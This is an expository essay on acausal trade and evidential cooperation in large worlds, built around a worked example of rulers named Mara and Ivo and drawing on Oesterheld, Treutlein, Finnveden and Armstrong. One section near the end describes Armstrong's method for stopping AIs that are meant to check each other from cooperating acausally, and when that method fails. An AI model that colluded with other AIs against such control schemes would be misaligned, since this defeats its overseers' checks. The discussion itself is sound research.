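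As Fox and his co-editors point out, we can also analyse ordinary trade by asking which program does best across all environments, including those in which others make promises and threats. So choosing a policy in advance is a way of reasoning that the parties to an acausal trade might use, but it doesn't make the trade acausal.

It is also unfinished. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a defence of functional decision theory, acknowledges two gaps in that close relative of UDT. A full statement of the theory requires an account of what would follow if something logically impossible were true. T's agent needs this to work out what the other program would do if its own program gave an output that it doesn't in fact give. The theory also requires a notion of similarity between algorithms, which is a problem for anyone who hoped that prediction would make similarity unnecessary.

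### Agents in separate rooms

Armstrong's series on LessWrong begins with a model described without reference to algorithms. Each of N rooms has some probability of containing an agent. An agent can act only in its own room, where it can give up some of its own utility to increase that of agents elsewhere. The agents never meet, are unsure who else exists or what the others want, and may not know how many rooms there are. Armstrong leaves out infinite universes and the problem of bargaining, and counts a deal as fair if both sides benefit equally, each by its own measure.

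Take two rooms, and suppose that an agent loses x²/2 units by giving the other agent x units, so each additional unit it gives takes more from it than the last. If both agents certainly exist, and each expects the other to match its gift, each should give one unit. Each then loses half a unit and receives one, for a net gain of half a unit.

Now suppose each agent thinks the other is only 50% likely to exist. A matching gift is then worth half as much on average, so each should give only half a unit. Each loses an eighth of a unit by giving and receives a quarter on average, for a net gain of an eighth. Halving the chance that the other agent exists cuts the net gain to a quarter of what it was.

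Armstrong calls this a "double decrease". A less likely partner brings in less help, and each agent responds by giving less. In a later LessWrong post, he adds that the effect is worse if some agents take part only when they can see an actual gain for themselves.

In the same post he imagines that disembodied representatives of the two goals negotiate before anyone exists. If the agents are equally likely to exist, the representatives agree that each agent will give the full unit, however unlikely the other is to exist. Judged in advance, this agreement benefits both goals. But an agent that does exist, and thinks its partner is only 20% likely to, has to give up half a unit for an expected fifth of a unit.

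A thoroughly updateless agent would accept the deal. Armstrong thinks it shouldn't, and compares the deal to insurance against never existing, which is always offered too late to be worth buying. People can commit to a policy before a coin toss, but not before they exist. Armstrong makes an exception if the worlds where we don't exist are real and we care what happens in them, because he regards this as classic acausal trade. His argument counts against the broadest form of the policy view, but not against trade between agents who may both exist.

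### Cheating at the last moment

Suppose Mara fully intends to plant gardens but reconsiders on the morning she is due to start. Ivo has either built his towers or not. Why shouldn't she back out and build a tower for herself?

Fox and his co-editors answer that a sufficiently intelligent partner could predict this choice too. If Ivo can foresee that she will back out, he won't have built the towers. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to town only if she believes he will pay her when they arrive. Once he is safe, he would be better off keeping his money. But if she can tell that he would keep it, she leaves him in the desert.

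The driver can question the man and watch his face, but Ivo has to foresee a change of mind in someone he has never met. It isn't enough for his forecasts to be right most of the time. Suppose he builds towers for 95% of the rulers who plant gardens, but also for 75% of the cheats, because he detects only a quarter of those who back out at the last moment. The dependence is then 0.2, and Mara can expect 2.85 towers if she plants and 3.25 if she cheats, even though Ivo's forecasts are right more than nine times in ten if only one ruler in twenty is a cheat.

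So a predictor with an excellent record may still not be a deterrent. Ivo has to be good at telling steadfast rulers from those who waver at the end, and rulers who waver may be rare and hard to understand.

Poor prediction exposes Ivo to an occasional cheat, and it can also remove both agents' reason to trade. If Mara knows that his forecast would hardly change with her decision, she has no reason to plant gardens. If Ivo can work out that she reasons this way, he has no reason to build towers either. The editors mention that a trade can also fail when one agent is foolish enough to defect and the other is clever enough to foresee it.

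Some critics would object even if Ivo were an excellent predictor. By Schwarz's reasoning in *On Functional Decision Theory*, Mara is better off being the kind of ruler who never backs out, but on the morning itself she still gains a tower by backing out. The reply to the cheating objection works for those who already think she should take into account what her choice implies about Ivo's forecast.

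In a LessWrong post about unusual agents, Armstrong found a different weakness in the reply. Distant partners know nothing specific about anyone here and have at most a statistical picture of what kinds of agent the universe contains. In his example, all humans have the same goals and choose one person to decide what humanity will do. Her way of making decisions happens to have no connection with anyone else's. Distant agents will treat humanity the same way whatever she decides, so she can defect without losing anything.

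Humanity could not exploit this on purpose, because deliberately choosing an unusual agent would make the choice less surprising. Being unusual also has a drawback, since an agent nobody expects to exist can't let distant partners know that it has something to offer or wants something. Armstrong thinks acausal trade might not happen at all if all agents are unusual enough and their goals are different enough.

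## The correlation view: cooperation among agents with different values

On the prediction view, Mara has to know how Ivo would respond to her choice, but she knows almost nothing about him. On the correlation view, she only has to believe that many distant rulers make decisions much as she does, and that some of them want things other than towers.

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) bases evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) on this idea and on the premise that the universe is large enough to contain a great many such agents. If we promote values other than our own, this is evidence that similar reasoners elsewhere are doing the same, and some of them will be promoting ours.

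### Different goals, same reasoning

The players in Hofstadter's game all wanted dollars, but each wanted them for their own bank account. In Oesterheld's version, each of twenty players can either add $2 to everyone else's payoff or add $5 to their own. They get $38 each if all of them add to the others' payoffs and $5 each if all of them add to their own. The organiser has chosen players who think alike about odd problems like this one, so a player who decides to be generous should expect most of the others to be generous too. If some players wanted towers, others gardens and others bells instead of money, they could still reason in the same way.

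His main example involves someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world with hardly any left. She can reduce it a little more, which is worth 1 to her, or create a happy society of artists and scientists, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value such things. Somewhere else, an agent who cares about art lives in a world full of it, where she could easily relieve a lot of suffering. Both would do better if each helped the other's cause.

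Oesterheld argues that people with very different values can still reason alike, because a decision theory tells agents how to pursue their goals, whatever those goals are. He imagines twenty sadists playing the same game for hours of torture instead of dollars. They have as much reason to cooperate as anyone else. This shows that agents can share a way of reasoning without sharing values, but it doesn't show how often they do. Oesterheld accepts that reasoning and values may be correlated to some extent, but doubts that the effect is strong enough to matter much.

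The argument also limits whose behaviour Mara can learn about. If she plants gardens because she likes the smell, she learns nothing about rulers who don't care for it, and if her reason is that she accepts superrationality, she learns nothing about rulers who reject it.

She also cannot bias the reasoning in her own favour. If a player called Dennis adopts the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis" because it serves him, he should expect a player called Dana to make an exception for Dana for the same reason.

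### How weak the correlation can be

Few distant agents will resemble Mara closely, but Oesterheld replies that there may be so many agents that this doesn't matter. For example, 99.99% of agents might have no connection with our decision while a billion others do. If our cooperating makes each of those billion one percentage point more likely to cooperate, we can expect ten million more cooperators.

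If the agents decide more or less independently, the ten million are almost certain, so this is not a bet on a tiny chance of an enormous prize. Oesterheld compares it to a box of a million balls, each with a one in a thousand chance of being blue. The box almost certainly contains some blue balls.

Oesterheld thinks a few agents might be inclined to do the opposite of what we do, but learning that one agent had cooperated would normally make us think cooperation slightly more common. The amount of opposition possible is also limited, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing.

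A count of extra cooperators is still incomplete, because some of the agents who resemble Mara also want towers and will stop building them if they cooperate.

### Three groups, each helping the next

Mara, Ivo and Oona formed a ring in which each ruler could help only the next, which illustrated Drescher's idea that the person I help need not be the person who helps me. Now put a million rulers in each position:

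| Group | What one ruler can make for their own group | What one ruler can make for the next group |
|---|---|---|
| Mara's (wants towers) | 1 tower | 3 gardens for Ivo's group |
| Ivo's (wants gardens) | 1 garden | 3 bells for Oona's group |
| Oona's (wants bells) | 1 bell | 3 towers for Mara's group |

The universe gains a million of each thing if all the rulers serve themselves, and three million of each if they all help the next group. No two groups exchange anything, since Mara's group gives gardens to Ivo's but gets its towers from Oona's.

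Suppose that if Mara helps, each ruler in Oona's group is two percentage points more likely to help. The other tower-lovers resemble her more, so each of them is five points more likely to help. If she helps, she can expect 60,000 extra towers from Oona's group (1,000,000 × 0.02 × 3) and about 50,000 fewer from her own, because she and about 50,000 others will be planting gardens. The gain is larger than the loss, so she should help. She can leave Ivo's group out of the calculation because its rulers can't make towers.

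With only one ruler in each position, the same two points would get Mara 0.06 of a tower at the cost of a whole one. In a large population, the tower she gives up herself hardly counts. If her helping makes each member of Oona's group likelier to help by d, and each member of her own group likelier by s, she should help when

3 × d > s, which is to say, when d/s > 1/3.

The threshold is again one third, but it now applies to the ratio of two correlations, both of which can be very small. If s were eight points instead of five, Mara's group would lose 80,000 towers to gain 60,000, and she should build her own.

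Oesterheld gives a similar case with six players in a ring, each of whom can give the next player $5 or keep $2. If they played repeatedly, ordinary self-interest could also sustain cooperation, but a reward for generosity would have to pass through all the other players to reach the giver, and one unreliable player could stop it. The correlation between a player's choice and that of the player before her doesn't depend on the length of the ring.

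He then opens the ring into a long line, so that the first player has nobody to receive money from. Players who don't know their positions should cooperate, because each of them probably has someone in front. If they do know their positions, the first player has no reason to give. The second can work this out, so he expects nothing from the first and has no reason to give either, and so on down the line. They still cooperate if they choose a policy before learning their positions, as Wei Dai's updateless agent would, or perhaps if those far down the line don't think about the first player.

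Drescher's argument left it unclear whether Mara should help a ruler who never helps anyone. Oesterheld thinks she can safely leave out agents who don't cooperate superrationally, because all superrational agents can see that this rule will never exclude them. If Mara adopted a narrower rule, such as helping only those who can help her, that would be evidence that others are adopting rules that exclude her.

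### Acting on one compromise

The rulers in the ring had only two options, but agents who could promote many values to different degrees need a way to decide how much each value should count. Oesterheld proposes that they all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utility functions, each in their own part of the universe.

He argues against giving one's own values even slightly more weight than others' values. Suppose Mara wants towers and can make ten towers or eleven gardens, while Ivo wants gardens and can make ten gardens or eleven towers. If each gives their own goal 20% more weight than the other's, each makes what they want themselves and gets ten. If they weigh the two goals equally, each makes what the other wants, and both get eleven.

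But this assumes that their choices match perfectly. Oesterheld also derives the rule that cooperation is worthwhile only if the dependence between choices exceeds the cost divided by the benefit. By this rule, swapping ten for eleven is worthwhile only if their choices match more than 95% of the time. In a large population, complete impartiality makes sense only if Mara's choice predicts what strangers do as well as it predicts what other tower-lovers do. Oesterheld acknowledges that his analysis often relies on perfect correlation.

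The weights are also hard to choose, because utilities have no natural common scale. Doubling all the numbers in Ivo's utility function doesn't change his preferences, but it doubles their influence on the sum. One could score everyone's best outcome as 1 and their worst as 0. Oesterheld objects that a millionaire who compromised with a beggar on these terms would spend half her resources on his wishes and get little in return, so she would have no reason to join. He prefers weights that give everyone the same expected gain, but leaves open how to measure it.

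It also matters when the agents settle on the weights. In one of his examples, two agents will each get some control over a distant cake machine. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite taste. Each can send cake to himself or 20% more to the other, and neither knows which flavour the machine makes. Say that this means one cake or 1.2, that the flavours are equally likely, and that a cake is worth 2 to the agent who prefers its flavour and 1 to the other. Each agent can then expect:

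| Policy | Average value to each agent |
|---|---|
| Each keeps his own cake | 1.5 |
| They learn the flavour first, then each sends cake to the other | 1.8 |
| They agree in advance that all the cake goes to whoever prefers it | 2.2 |

The last policy is best before the agents know the flavour, but it leaves one of them with no cake. He will be tempted to propose new weights once he learns the flavour, so the policy works only if agents stick to a compromise after learning that they have lost by it.

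Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats the choice of a compromise as a bargaining problem. In his full model, each agent has a type, which combines its values with its circumstances. Agents know their own type and have beliefs about how common the other types are. He usually assumes that the benefits an agent gets from different places add up, which excludes agents who care about the average happiness of all beings.

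Treutlein proves that everyone has to maximise the same weighted sum to reach an outcome that can't be improved for one agent without making another worse off. This supports Oesterheld's proposal. But Treutlein thinks it is a mistake to fix a common scale first and accept whatever outcome follows, because some agents may end up worse off than without a compromise. He would rather choose the outcome directly and let it determine the weights.

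One of his examples has two agents, Alice and Bob, with 10 and 5 units of resources. Alice gets one unit of utility from each unit of resources either agent spends on her goal. Bob's goal has diminishing returns in each place, so spending x units on it in one place gives him √(2x). If each spends only on their own goal, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. If Alice spends 2 units on Bob's goal and Bob spends 3 on hers, Alice gets 8 + 3 = 11 and Bob gets √4 + √4 = 4.

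Many other divisions would also benefit both of them. Treutlein suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains. Each would then spend about 1.85 units on Bob's goal, giving Alice 11.3 and Bob 3.84. They never bargain, but this solution follows from a few plausible principles, so similar reasoners might each find it independently.

In a standard equilibrium of Treutlein's model, every agent serves only itself. He therefore uses dependency equilibria, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. In a dependency equilibrium, the agents share a belief about how all their actions are related, and each takes an action at least as good as any alternative, given what each option implies about the others' actions. Treutlein proves that any outcome that everyone prefers to the selfish equilibrium can be a dependency equilibrium. The agents can therefore cooperate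 without contradicting their own beliefs, but a great many outcomes are possible, and they have no indication of which to expect.

Some agents might also do better by forming a smaller group, and Treutlein shows that the Nash solution is sometimes vulnerable to this. If benefits add up across places, there is always some compromise that no group would gain by leaving, as long as each group assumes that the remaining agents would pursue their own interests in the way that is worst for it. If the remaining agents would instead go back to serving themselves, there may be no such compromise.

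### Why nobody needs to check

In ordinary cooperation, people can benefit from looking generous without being generous. Ivo can't see Mara, so she gains nothing by looking generous. If she looks for ways to do less for his values than she pretends to, this is evidence that similar reasoners are doing the same with her values. Oesterheld concludes that only a sincere effort to help is worth making, and that worrying about cheats is also a waste of time.

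This answer depends on how strongly Mara's choice is correlated with those of other rulers. If she thinks her temptation to cheat is a quirk of her own, she can infer little from it about what they will do.

Checking what the other players will do can even do harm. In another of Oesterheld's cases, a player is about to post her "C" when the postal worker tells her that 18 of the 19 other players will defect. Postal workers have seen many of these games, and their predictions are nearly flawless. She now has much better evidence about the others than her own choice could give her, so she should defect. She should also defect if she hears that everyone else will cooperate. If all the players get reports like this, they all defect and do worse than they would have without them.

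On the prediction view, by contrast, Mara and Ivo can't trade until they know a lot about each other. Nguyen and Aldred's FAQ suggests that this difference arises because the two views involve learning different kinds of things. This seems right, since learning how Ivo's choice depends on hers helps Mara, but learning what he has chosen removes her evidential reason to help.

Oesterheld regards superrationality as a special case of acausal trade in which the agents don't have to model each other, because their existing knowledge implies that their choices are correlated. This avoids the regress of predictions about predictions, and he thinks it makes superrationality much easier for humans to use.

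Treutlein sees no principled distinction between the two. To infer Ivo's choice from her own, Mara has to ask what a similar but not identical mind would do in a similar but not identical position, while Ivo asks the same about her. Max Daniel, who read a draft of Treutlein's work, said this problem was connected to his doubts about whether ECL has practical implications for humans, and that writers on ECL had paid it too little attention.

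Mara doesn't have to find a particular partner and work out his thoughts. But she does need a theory of how rulers like her decide, and some idea of what they tend to want. Oesterheld looks for clues to their values in biological and cultural evolution. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* makes a more modest guess, that agents who think about ECL generally prefer more resources to fewer.

### Which of her acts corresponds to which of theirs

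Hofstadter gave no rule for deciding whether two different acts count as the same choice. The problem is worse in a large universe, where agents may have completely different options. For example, if Mara plants gardens, it is unclear whether this is evidence that a distant ruler builds towers or only that the ruler plants something.

Oesterheld suspects that there is no simple general answer, but points out that people are good at judging particular cases. Suppose we see Anna hurt her right arm and bandage it with her left hand. When Bob hurts his left arm, we expect him to bandage it with his right hand. We don't expect him to bandage his right arm, or Anna's, because we base our prediction on Anna's reason for acting rather than on her exact movements.

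In an example from *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an agent decides whether to clap her hands, which determines whether she keeps some money or gives it to someone else. The other agents have different options, but they think as she does. She should therefore describe her choice as keeping or giving, and expect the others to describe theirs the same way. Similarly, agents everywhere might see themselves as facing a single decision about whether to cooperate with others who take part in ECL.

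In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden turns this into a procedure. An agent looks for a joint plan that gives everyone a part, and under which each agent expects to do better by following the procedure than by serving only their own values. The plan should also be fair, or otherwise easy for others to settle on. Alice's decision to use the procedure is then evidence that Bob is using it too, even if their parts in the plan are quite different.

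In Finnveden's example, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can give Alice any amount he likes. Each thinks their own use of the procedure makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to use it. If the procedure has Bob give $2.33, Alice expects to gain 0.5 × $2.33 − $1 and Bob expects to gain 0.5 × $5 − $2.33, which is about 17 cents each.

Finnveden also calculates when such a deal is possible. Some deal benefits both agents if the product of four numbers is greater than one: the two probability differences and the amount of good each agent can do the other per dollar given up. Here the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1, or 1.25. If each difference were only 0.4, the product would be 0.8. Alice would then need more than $2.50 from Bob, but Bob would benefit only if he gave less than $2.

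The procedure doesn't always work. In one of Finnveden's cases, two players can each gain $2 by cooperating in a way that costs a third player $2. If the third joined in, the total gain for all three would rise from $2 to $3. But to make sure she lost nothing, the other two would have to settle for $1.50 each, so they do better by leaving her out. The procedure recommends including her, but Finnveden thinks the other two probably wouldn't follow it. The procedure also assumes that agents know one another's beliefs, and he isn't sure it would still work if everyone were guessing at them.

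A more basic difficulty is that agents could describe the same choice in several ways. Mara might see herself as choosing whether to help other reasoners, or whether to help only those who are worse off than she is. Neither rule mentions her by name, so the reply to Dennis excludes neither. If distant rulers settle on different descriptions, her decision will be weaker evidence about theirs than she hopes.

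### Correlation with one's own kind

With the three groups, Mara has to compare two correlations, one with rulers who share her values and one with rulers who don't. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* makes the same comparison in a model with a million agents, of whom 10,000 share your values. Each agent can either put $1 toward their own values or spread $3 evenly over everyone's. Your choice makes each agent who shares your values 0.2 percentage points more likely to choose as you do, and each of the others 0.1 percentage points more likely. If you put $1 toward your own values, they gain about $21, almost all of it from like-minded agents who do the same. If you spread $3 over everyone's, your values gain about $30, almost all of it from agents with other values who also spread theirs.

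If both correlations were ten times smaller, the comparison would be about the same in a large enough population. If only the correlation with agents who have other values fell, from 0.1 points to 0.05, sharing would be worth about $15.50, and keeping the dollar would be better.

Finnveden reaches a similar result with agents who want paperclips and agents who want staples. The first kind can make six staples with the resources it needs for one paperclip, while the second can make one paperclip with the resources it needs for one staple. If there is one of each and the probability difference is 0.1 both ways, his test gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, so no deal is possible. If there are vast numbers of each, and every agent has a difference of 0.2 with its own kind, the test uses the ratios and gives (0.1/0.2) × (0.1/0.2) × 6 = 1.5, so a deal is possible even though the two kinds resemble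 each other no more than before.

Finnveden expects agents to be more closely correlated with those who are more like them, but he considers a possible exception. Suppose a person follows EDT and thinks that hardly any other humans do, but that many artificial intelligences (AIs) will. She might then see her choice as better evidence of what the average AI will do than of what the average human will do. For the same reason, an AI that follows EDT would see little connection between its choice and those of most humans. Finnveden therefore thinks that whatever makes one side more willing to cooperate would make the other less willing.

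The most serious objection to ECL is that agents may plausibly be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't, as DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*. He therefore doubts that ECL should guide what humans and early AIs do, and probably advanced AIs too. Suppose Mara's choice made other tower-lovers thirty percentage points more likely to help, but Oona's group still only two points more likely. Mara would give up 300,000 towers to gain 60,000. Adding more rulers to each group would increase the loss.

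Oesterheld replies that a decision theory is compatible with almost any values, so agents who share one needn't share the other. But people might learn both their values and their ways of reasoning from the same teachers, so the two could often go together even if neither logically implied the other. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* describes the ratio of the two correlations as highly contested. Chi Nguyen, a coauthor, thinks it is high enough to make cooperation worthwhile, but the post takes no position on what range is plausible.

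## How cut off from each other must the parties be?

Mara and Ivo live so far apart that nothing either of them does will ever reach the other. Most of the cases that writers discuss are much less extreme. Hofstadter's players had telephones, and two prisoners in separate cells may meet again when they get out. People who call cooperation acausal might have any of four conditions in mind:

- *Silence*: the parties cannot communicate before they choose.
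- *Causal isolation*: neither party's choice can affect the other's choice.
- *Permanent separation*: nothing either party does will ever affect the other.
- *Separate origins*: no earlier event has influenced both parties.

Read literally, the EA Forum's condition that the agents cannot communicate with or affect each other requires silence and permanent separation. This is too strict even for the prisoner's dilemma, where each prisoner's sentence depends on what the other does. Yudkowsky and Soares describe twins who are silent and causally isolated but not permanently separated, since each twin's choice affects how much the other wins.

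In *"Fully" acausal trade*, Armstrong counts a game against a copy in the next room as acausal trade, even though the two will interact after both have chosen. He calls the trade "fully" acausal when the parties are permanently separated. None of these definitions requires the parties to have separate origins, a requirement that would rule out twins and copies.

### Why causal isolation matters most

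Suppose Mara and Ivo had written to each other for years before the expansion of space cut them off, and each had promised to help. When it is time to start work, Mara still gains a tower by breaking her promise, whatever Ivo does, and he will never find out. She may have learned from his letters how he thinks, and so how closely his choice is linked to hers, but she faces the same dilemma as before.

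The dilemma arises because Mara's choice can't affect Ivo's, not because they don't communicate. Suppose they have never exchanged a word, but Ivo has a telescope that lets him see Mara's fields before he decides, and he builds towers only if he sees gardens. She gets three towers if she plants and one if she doesn't, so under causal decision theory (CDT) she should plant. If the telescope breaks and she knows it, she has no reason under CDT to plant.

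The argument also doesn't require permanent separation. Leslie could touch his double, but the double still threw stones for his own reasons. Or suppose Mara is on Earth and Ivo is on Mars, which is always at least three light-minutes away. If they choose within a minute of each other, neither choice can affect the other, because each lies outside the other's light cone (the region a signal travelling at the speed of light could reach). They can still discuss the result that evening.

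Requiring permanent separation would also exclude people like Hofstadter's players, who wanted money to spend, because a partner in another galaxy could not give them any.

But later contact can give the parties an ordinary reason to cooperate. Suppose Ivo will visit Mara next year and can fine her the value of two towers if she kept her labour for herself. With the fine, keeping it gets her two towers instead of four if he helps, and leaves her one tower in debt if he doesn't. Helping gets her three towers if he helps and none if he doesn't. She does better by helping in both cases, and a follower of CDT would agree, even though neither ruler's choice affects the other's. So cooperation isn't acausal just because the parties' choices don't affect each other. The parties must also help because their choices are dependent, rather than because of what will happen to them afterwards.

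### Common causes and shared origins

If neither choice affects the other, something else has to explain why they match. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a general answer in *The Direction of Time*, which came out in 1956, three years after his death. Suppose that two events, A and B, happen together more often than they would if they were independent:

P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B).

According to Reichenbach's common cause principle, either one of the events causes the other or some earlier event C causes both. In the second case, A and B are independent once we know whether C happened. Reichenbach said that C "screens off" one event from the other.

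The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) assigns probabilities to Reichenbach's example of a travelling theatre company. The leading man and the leading lady are rarely ill, but they tend to be ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. Suppose their food is tainted 10% of the time, and each actor falls ill 80% of the time when it is and 10% when it isn't. Each is then ill 17% of the time. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill together about 2.9% of the time, but they are ill together 7.3% of the time.

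Choices can match in the same way. Suppose settlers from one ancient world colonised both Mara's planet and Ivo's, and were equally likely to have brought a tradition of generosity to both or to neither. Rulers raised in this tradition help strangers 90% of the time, and other rulers 10% of the time. Before Mara learns whether the settlers brought the tradition, the chance that Ivo helps is 82% if she helps and 18% if she doesn't. The dependence is 0.64, well above the one third she needs.

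Then she looks in the archives and learns that the settlers did bring the tradition. Whatever she does, Ivo is now 90% likely to help, so the dependence is zero. This seriously limits shared upbringing or training as a reason to cooperate, because people usually know how they were brought up. Such a background gives a follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) a reason to help only if she would learn something about it from her choice.

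Acts with a common cause don't have to look alike. English words beginning with F often have Spanish counterparts beginning with P, such as "fish" and "pez", because both languages descend from Proto-Indo-European. The Stanford Encyclopedia also mentions a regular correspondence between Latin "du" and Armenian "erk", which sound nothing like each other. Similarly, the same old tradition could lead one ruler to plant gardens and another to build towers.

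People can also be alike without their choices being connected. An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also called *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle*, describes two unrelated commuters, Harry and Johnny, who both dislike full trains and like dining cars. They tend to catch the same train because the same crowds and dining cars influence both of them. If they commuted in different cities, their tastes would be just as similar, but we could learn nothing about Johnny's choice of train from Harry's.

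Quantum mechanics seems to provide exceptions to Reichenbach's principle. Physicists can prepare two particles so that measuring their spins in the same direction always gives opposite results, although the earlier quantum state doesn't settle which result each will give. If Mara planted gardens only when her result was "up", and Ivo built towers only when his was "down", they would always both help or both refuse, without any earlier event that screened off the match. But this wouldn't give Mara a reason to help, because the correlation is between the particles and she needs one that involves her own decision. If she saw "up" and kept her labour anyway, Ivo's result would still have been "down".

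### When both parties solve the same problem

A shared program is an unusual common cause, because someone can know exactly what a program is without knowing what it will output. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky imagines a calculator on Mars and another on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. If you know the exact physical state of each, you have accounted for every common cause, so on the usual reading of a causal diagram, your uncertainty about one answer should be unrelated to your uncertainty about the other. But if you haven't done the multiplication, you are still confident that the calculators will agree, even though you don't know what either will show.

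*A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* explains that timeless decision theory deals with this by adding to the diagram a node for the abstract fact that 123 × 456 is 56,088. Arrows run from this node to every device that does the calculation. In the LessWrong discussion *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, a contributor observes that the node behaves very much like a cause. If two unreliable calculators show 17 for some other calculation and a third shows 18, we infer that the right answer is probably 17 and expect a fourth calculator to show 17 too.

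This kind of match doesn't need a common cause. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that any two calculators on Earth probably owe their existence to many of the same historical events. But if a distant species had discovered arithmetic for itself, its calculators would also show 56,088. This isn't a counterexample to Reichenbach's principle, at least if the probabilities in it are objective. Two working calculators are each certain to show 56,088, so the probability that both do equals the product of their separate probabilities, which means the results are not correlated in his sense. Only someone who hasn't worked out the answer has correlated expectations about them.

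A match between two parties is weaker evidence of a shared past if they could easily have arrived at it separately. *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) gives the example of two companies that sell T-shirts with the same elaborate pattern. We don't believe that their designers invented it independently. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, measure similarity by how much shorter the shortest joint description of two objects is than their shortest separate descriptions combined. Describing the T-shirt pattern once instead of twice saves a great deal. The digits of π look just as elaborate, but a short program can produce them, so a joint description saves little, and two people who both write out a thousand digits may never have met.

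For the same reason, parties with separate origins should expect to match only on fairly obvious terms. Mara might hope that a stranger would independently think of helping others as much as himself, but she could hardly expect him to come up with the same forty-clause treaty.

The parties also have to be working on the same problem. Somebody entered the same numbers into the two calculators, but nobody gave Mara and Ivo the same problem. If their histories are unconnected, Mara can only guess that Ivo's circumstances have led him to the problem she is working on.

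According to the earlier Stanford entry, Penrose and Percival suggested that a system isolated throughout the past is uncorrelated with the rest of the universe. The entry adds that hardly any such systems seem to exist, apart from those beyond cosmological horizons. If Ivo lived in one, only the logic of their problem, and no accident of upbringing or biology, could link his choice to Mara's. It is hard to say how strong that link would be. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* concludes that functional decision theory needs something like a formal theory of logical causality.

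### The next room and the next universe

Armstrong's copy has the same reason to match him whether it is in the next room or in another universe. Armstrong distinguishes the two cases because he had found a way to "break" acausal trade, described in his 2015 post *Acausal trade barriers*, that works only when the copy is in another universe. Some of his ideas for controlling artificial intelligences relied on the AIs working against each other, so he wanted to stop them from cooperating.

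In his example, Clippy wants paperclips and Stapley wants staples. Clippy can make either one paperclip or ten staples, and Stapley can make either one staple or ten paperclips. They are identical apart from their goals and locations, so they expect to make matching choices. Both cooperate, and each gets ten of what it wants instead of one.

Now suppose that Clippy is switched on only if an event X happens, which is almost certain. Armstrong replaces Clippy's original goal p, the number of paperclips, with

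p′ = p − E(p | not X).

The new goal is the number of paperclips minus the average number there would have been if X had not happened. Stapley can't tell whether Clippy is on, so if Stapley cooperates, it makes ten paperclips whether or not Clippy is on. Mutual cooperation is therefore worth 10 − 10 = 0 to Clippy. If both defect, Clippy makes one paperclip that wouldn't otherwise have existed, which is worth 1 − 0 = 1. If Stapley's goal is changed in the same way, both defect.

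One reader thought this was trivial, since agents will obviously defect if you change their goals to reward defection. The reply was that the formula subtracts whatever an agent gains from acausal trade, without anyone having to calculate it, and leaves what the agent achieves directly. That makes the formula useful, but it doesn't show that the original Clippy was wrong to cooperate. The new Clippy refuses to trade because it no longer values what it would get.

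Armstrong doesn't explain why the method fails in the next room, but his formula suggests a reason. Suppose Stapley orders ten paperclips, the door between the rooms then opens, and Stapley cancels the order if it finds that nobody ever switched Clippy on. Without Clippy there would then be no paperclips, so mutual cooperation is worth 10 − 0 = 10 to the new Clippy, while mutual defection is still worth 1, and the two cooperate again. The method works only if the other party will never find out whether its partner exists.

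In a comment on Armstrong's post, Daniel Kokotajlo suggested calling the next-room case "pre-causal acausal trade", because the phenomenon seemed to him exactly the same in both cases. This seems right as long as nobody expects rewards or punishments after the door opens.

Permanent separation makes it harder to learn whether the choices match. In *ACDT*, Armstrong describes an agent that starts from CDT but considers possible links between its decision and anything else in its picture of the world. It keeps the links that make its predictions more accurate. It learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem after trying both options a few times, and it learns to cooperate with an identical copy in much the same way.

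This agent could never test a link to a partner in another universe. Armstrong compares its position to a version of Newcomb's problem in which you never see the money and never find out whether there is a predictor. The money may go to a charity that may not exist. The agent could trade only by generalising from cases it can check. Armstrong adds that some people might see the agent's difficulty with such trades as an advantage. Mara has the same difficulty with Ivo. If he lived next door, she could compare their past choices before deciding whether the dependence was above one third.

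### When contact runs one way

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor examines the agent's earlier state to make a forecast, and the forecast determines what goes in the box. The agent's choice comes too late to affect either.

Yudkowsky and Soares show why the timing matters. Suppose that, before the predictor makes its forecast, someone offers a follower of CDT a binding commitment to take one box. She accepts, because the commitment will cause the predictor to fill the box. If the offer comes after the forecast, she refuses it and takes both boxes. So there is an ordinary causal reason to become someone who takes one box before the forecast is made, but any reason to take one box afterwards has to be acausal.

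The LessWrong post *Decision theory* describes an agent that imagines changing its own inner workings, which the predictor scans. These cause both the predictor's forecast and the agent's choice. The agent takes one box because it reasons that inner workings leading it to do so would also have led the predictor to fill that box. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* reaches a similar result for an updateless version of CDT. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent needs only a model of physical causes, because its decision rule physically influences the forecast. Twins in separate rooms have no such connection, so their cooperation is harder to explain causally.

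The same distinction applies to someone who has only read about the agent. Suppose a broadcast from Mara's planet reaches Ivo, but nothing from his planet will ever reach her. If the broadcast describes her character before she has decided whether to plant gardens, he may be able to forecast her choice. Her later choice can't change his forecast, so if she plants gardens because he has probably foreseen it, she is acting for an acausal reason.

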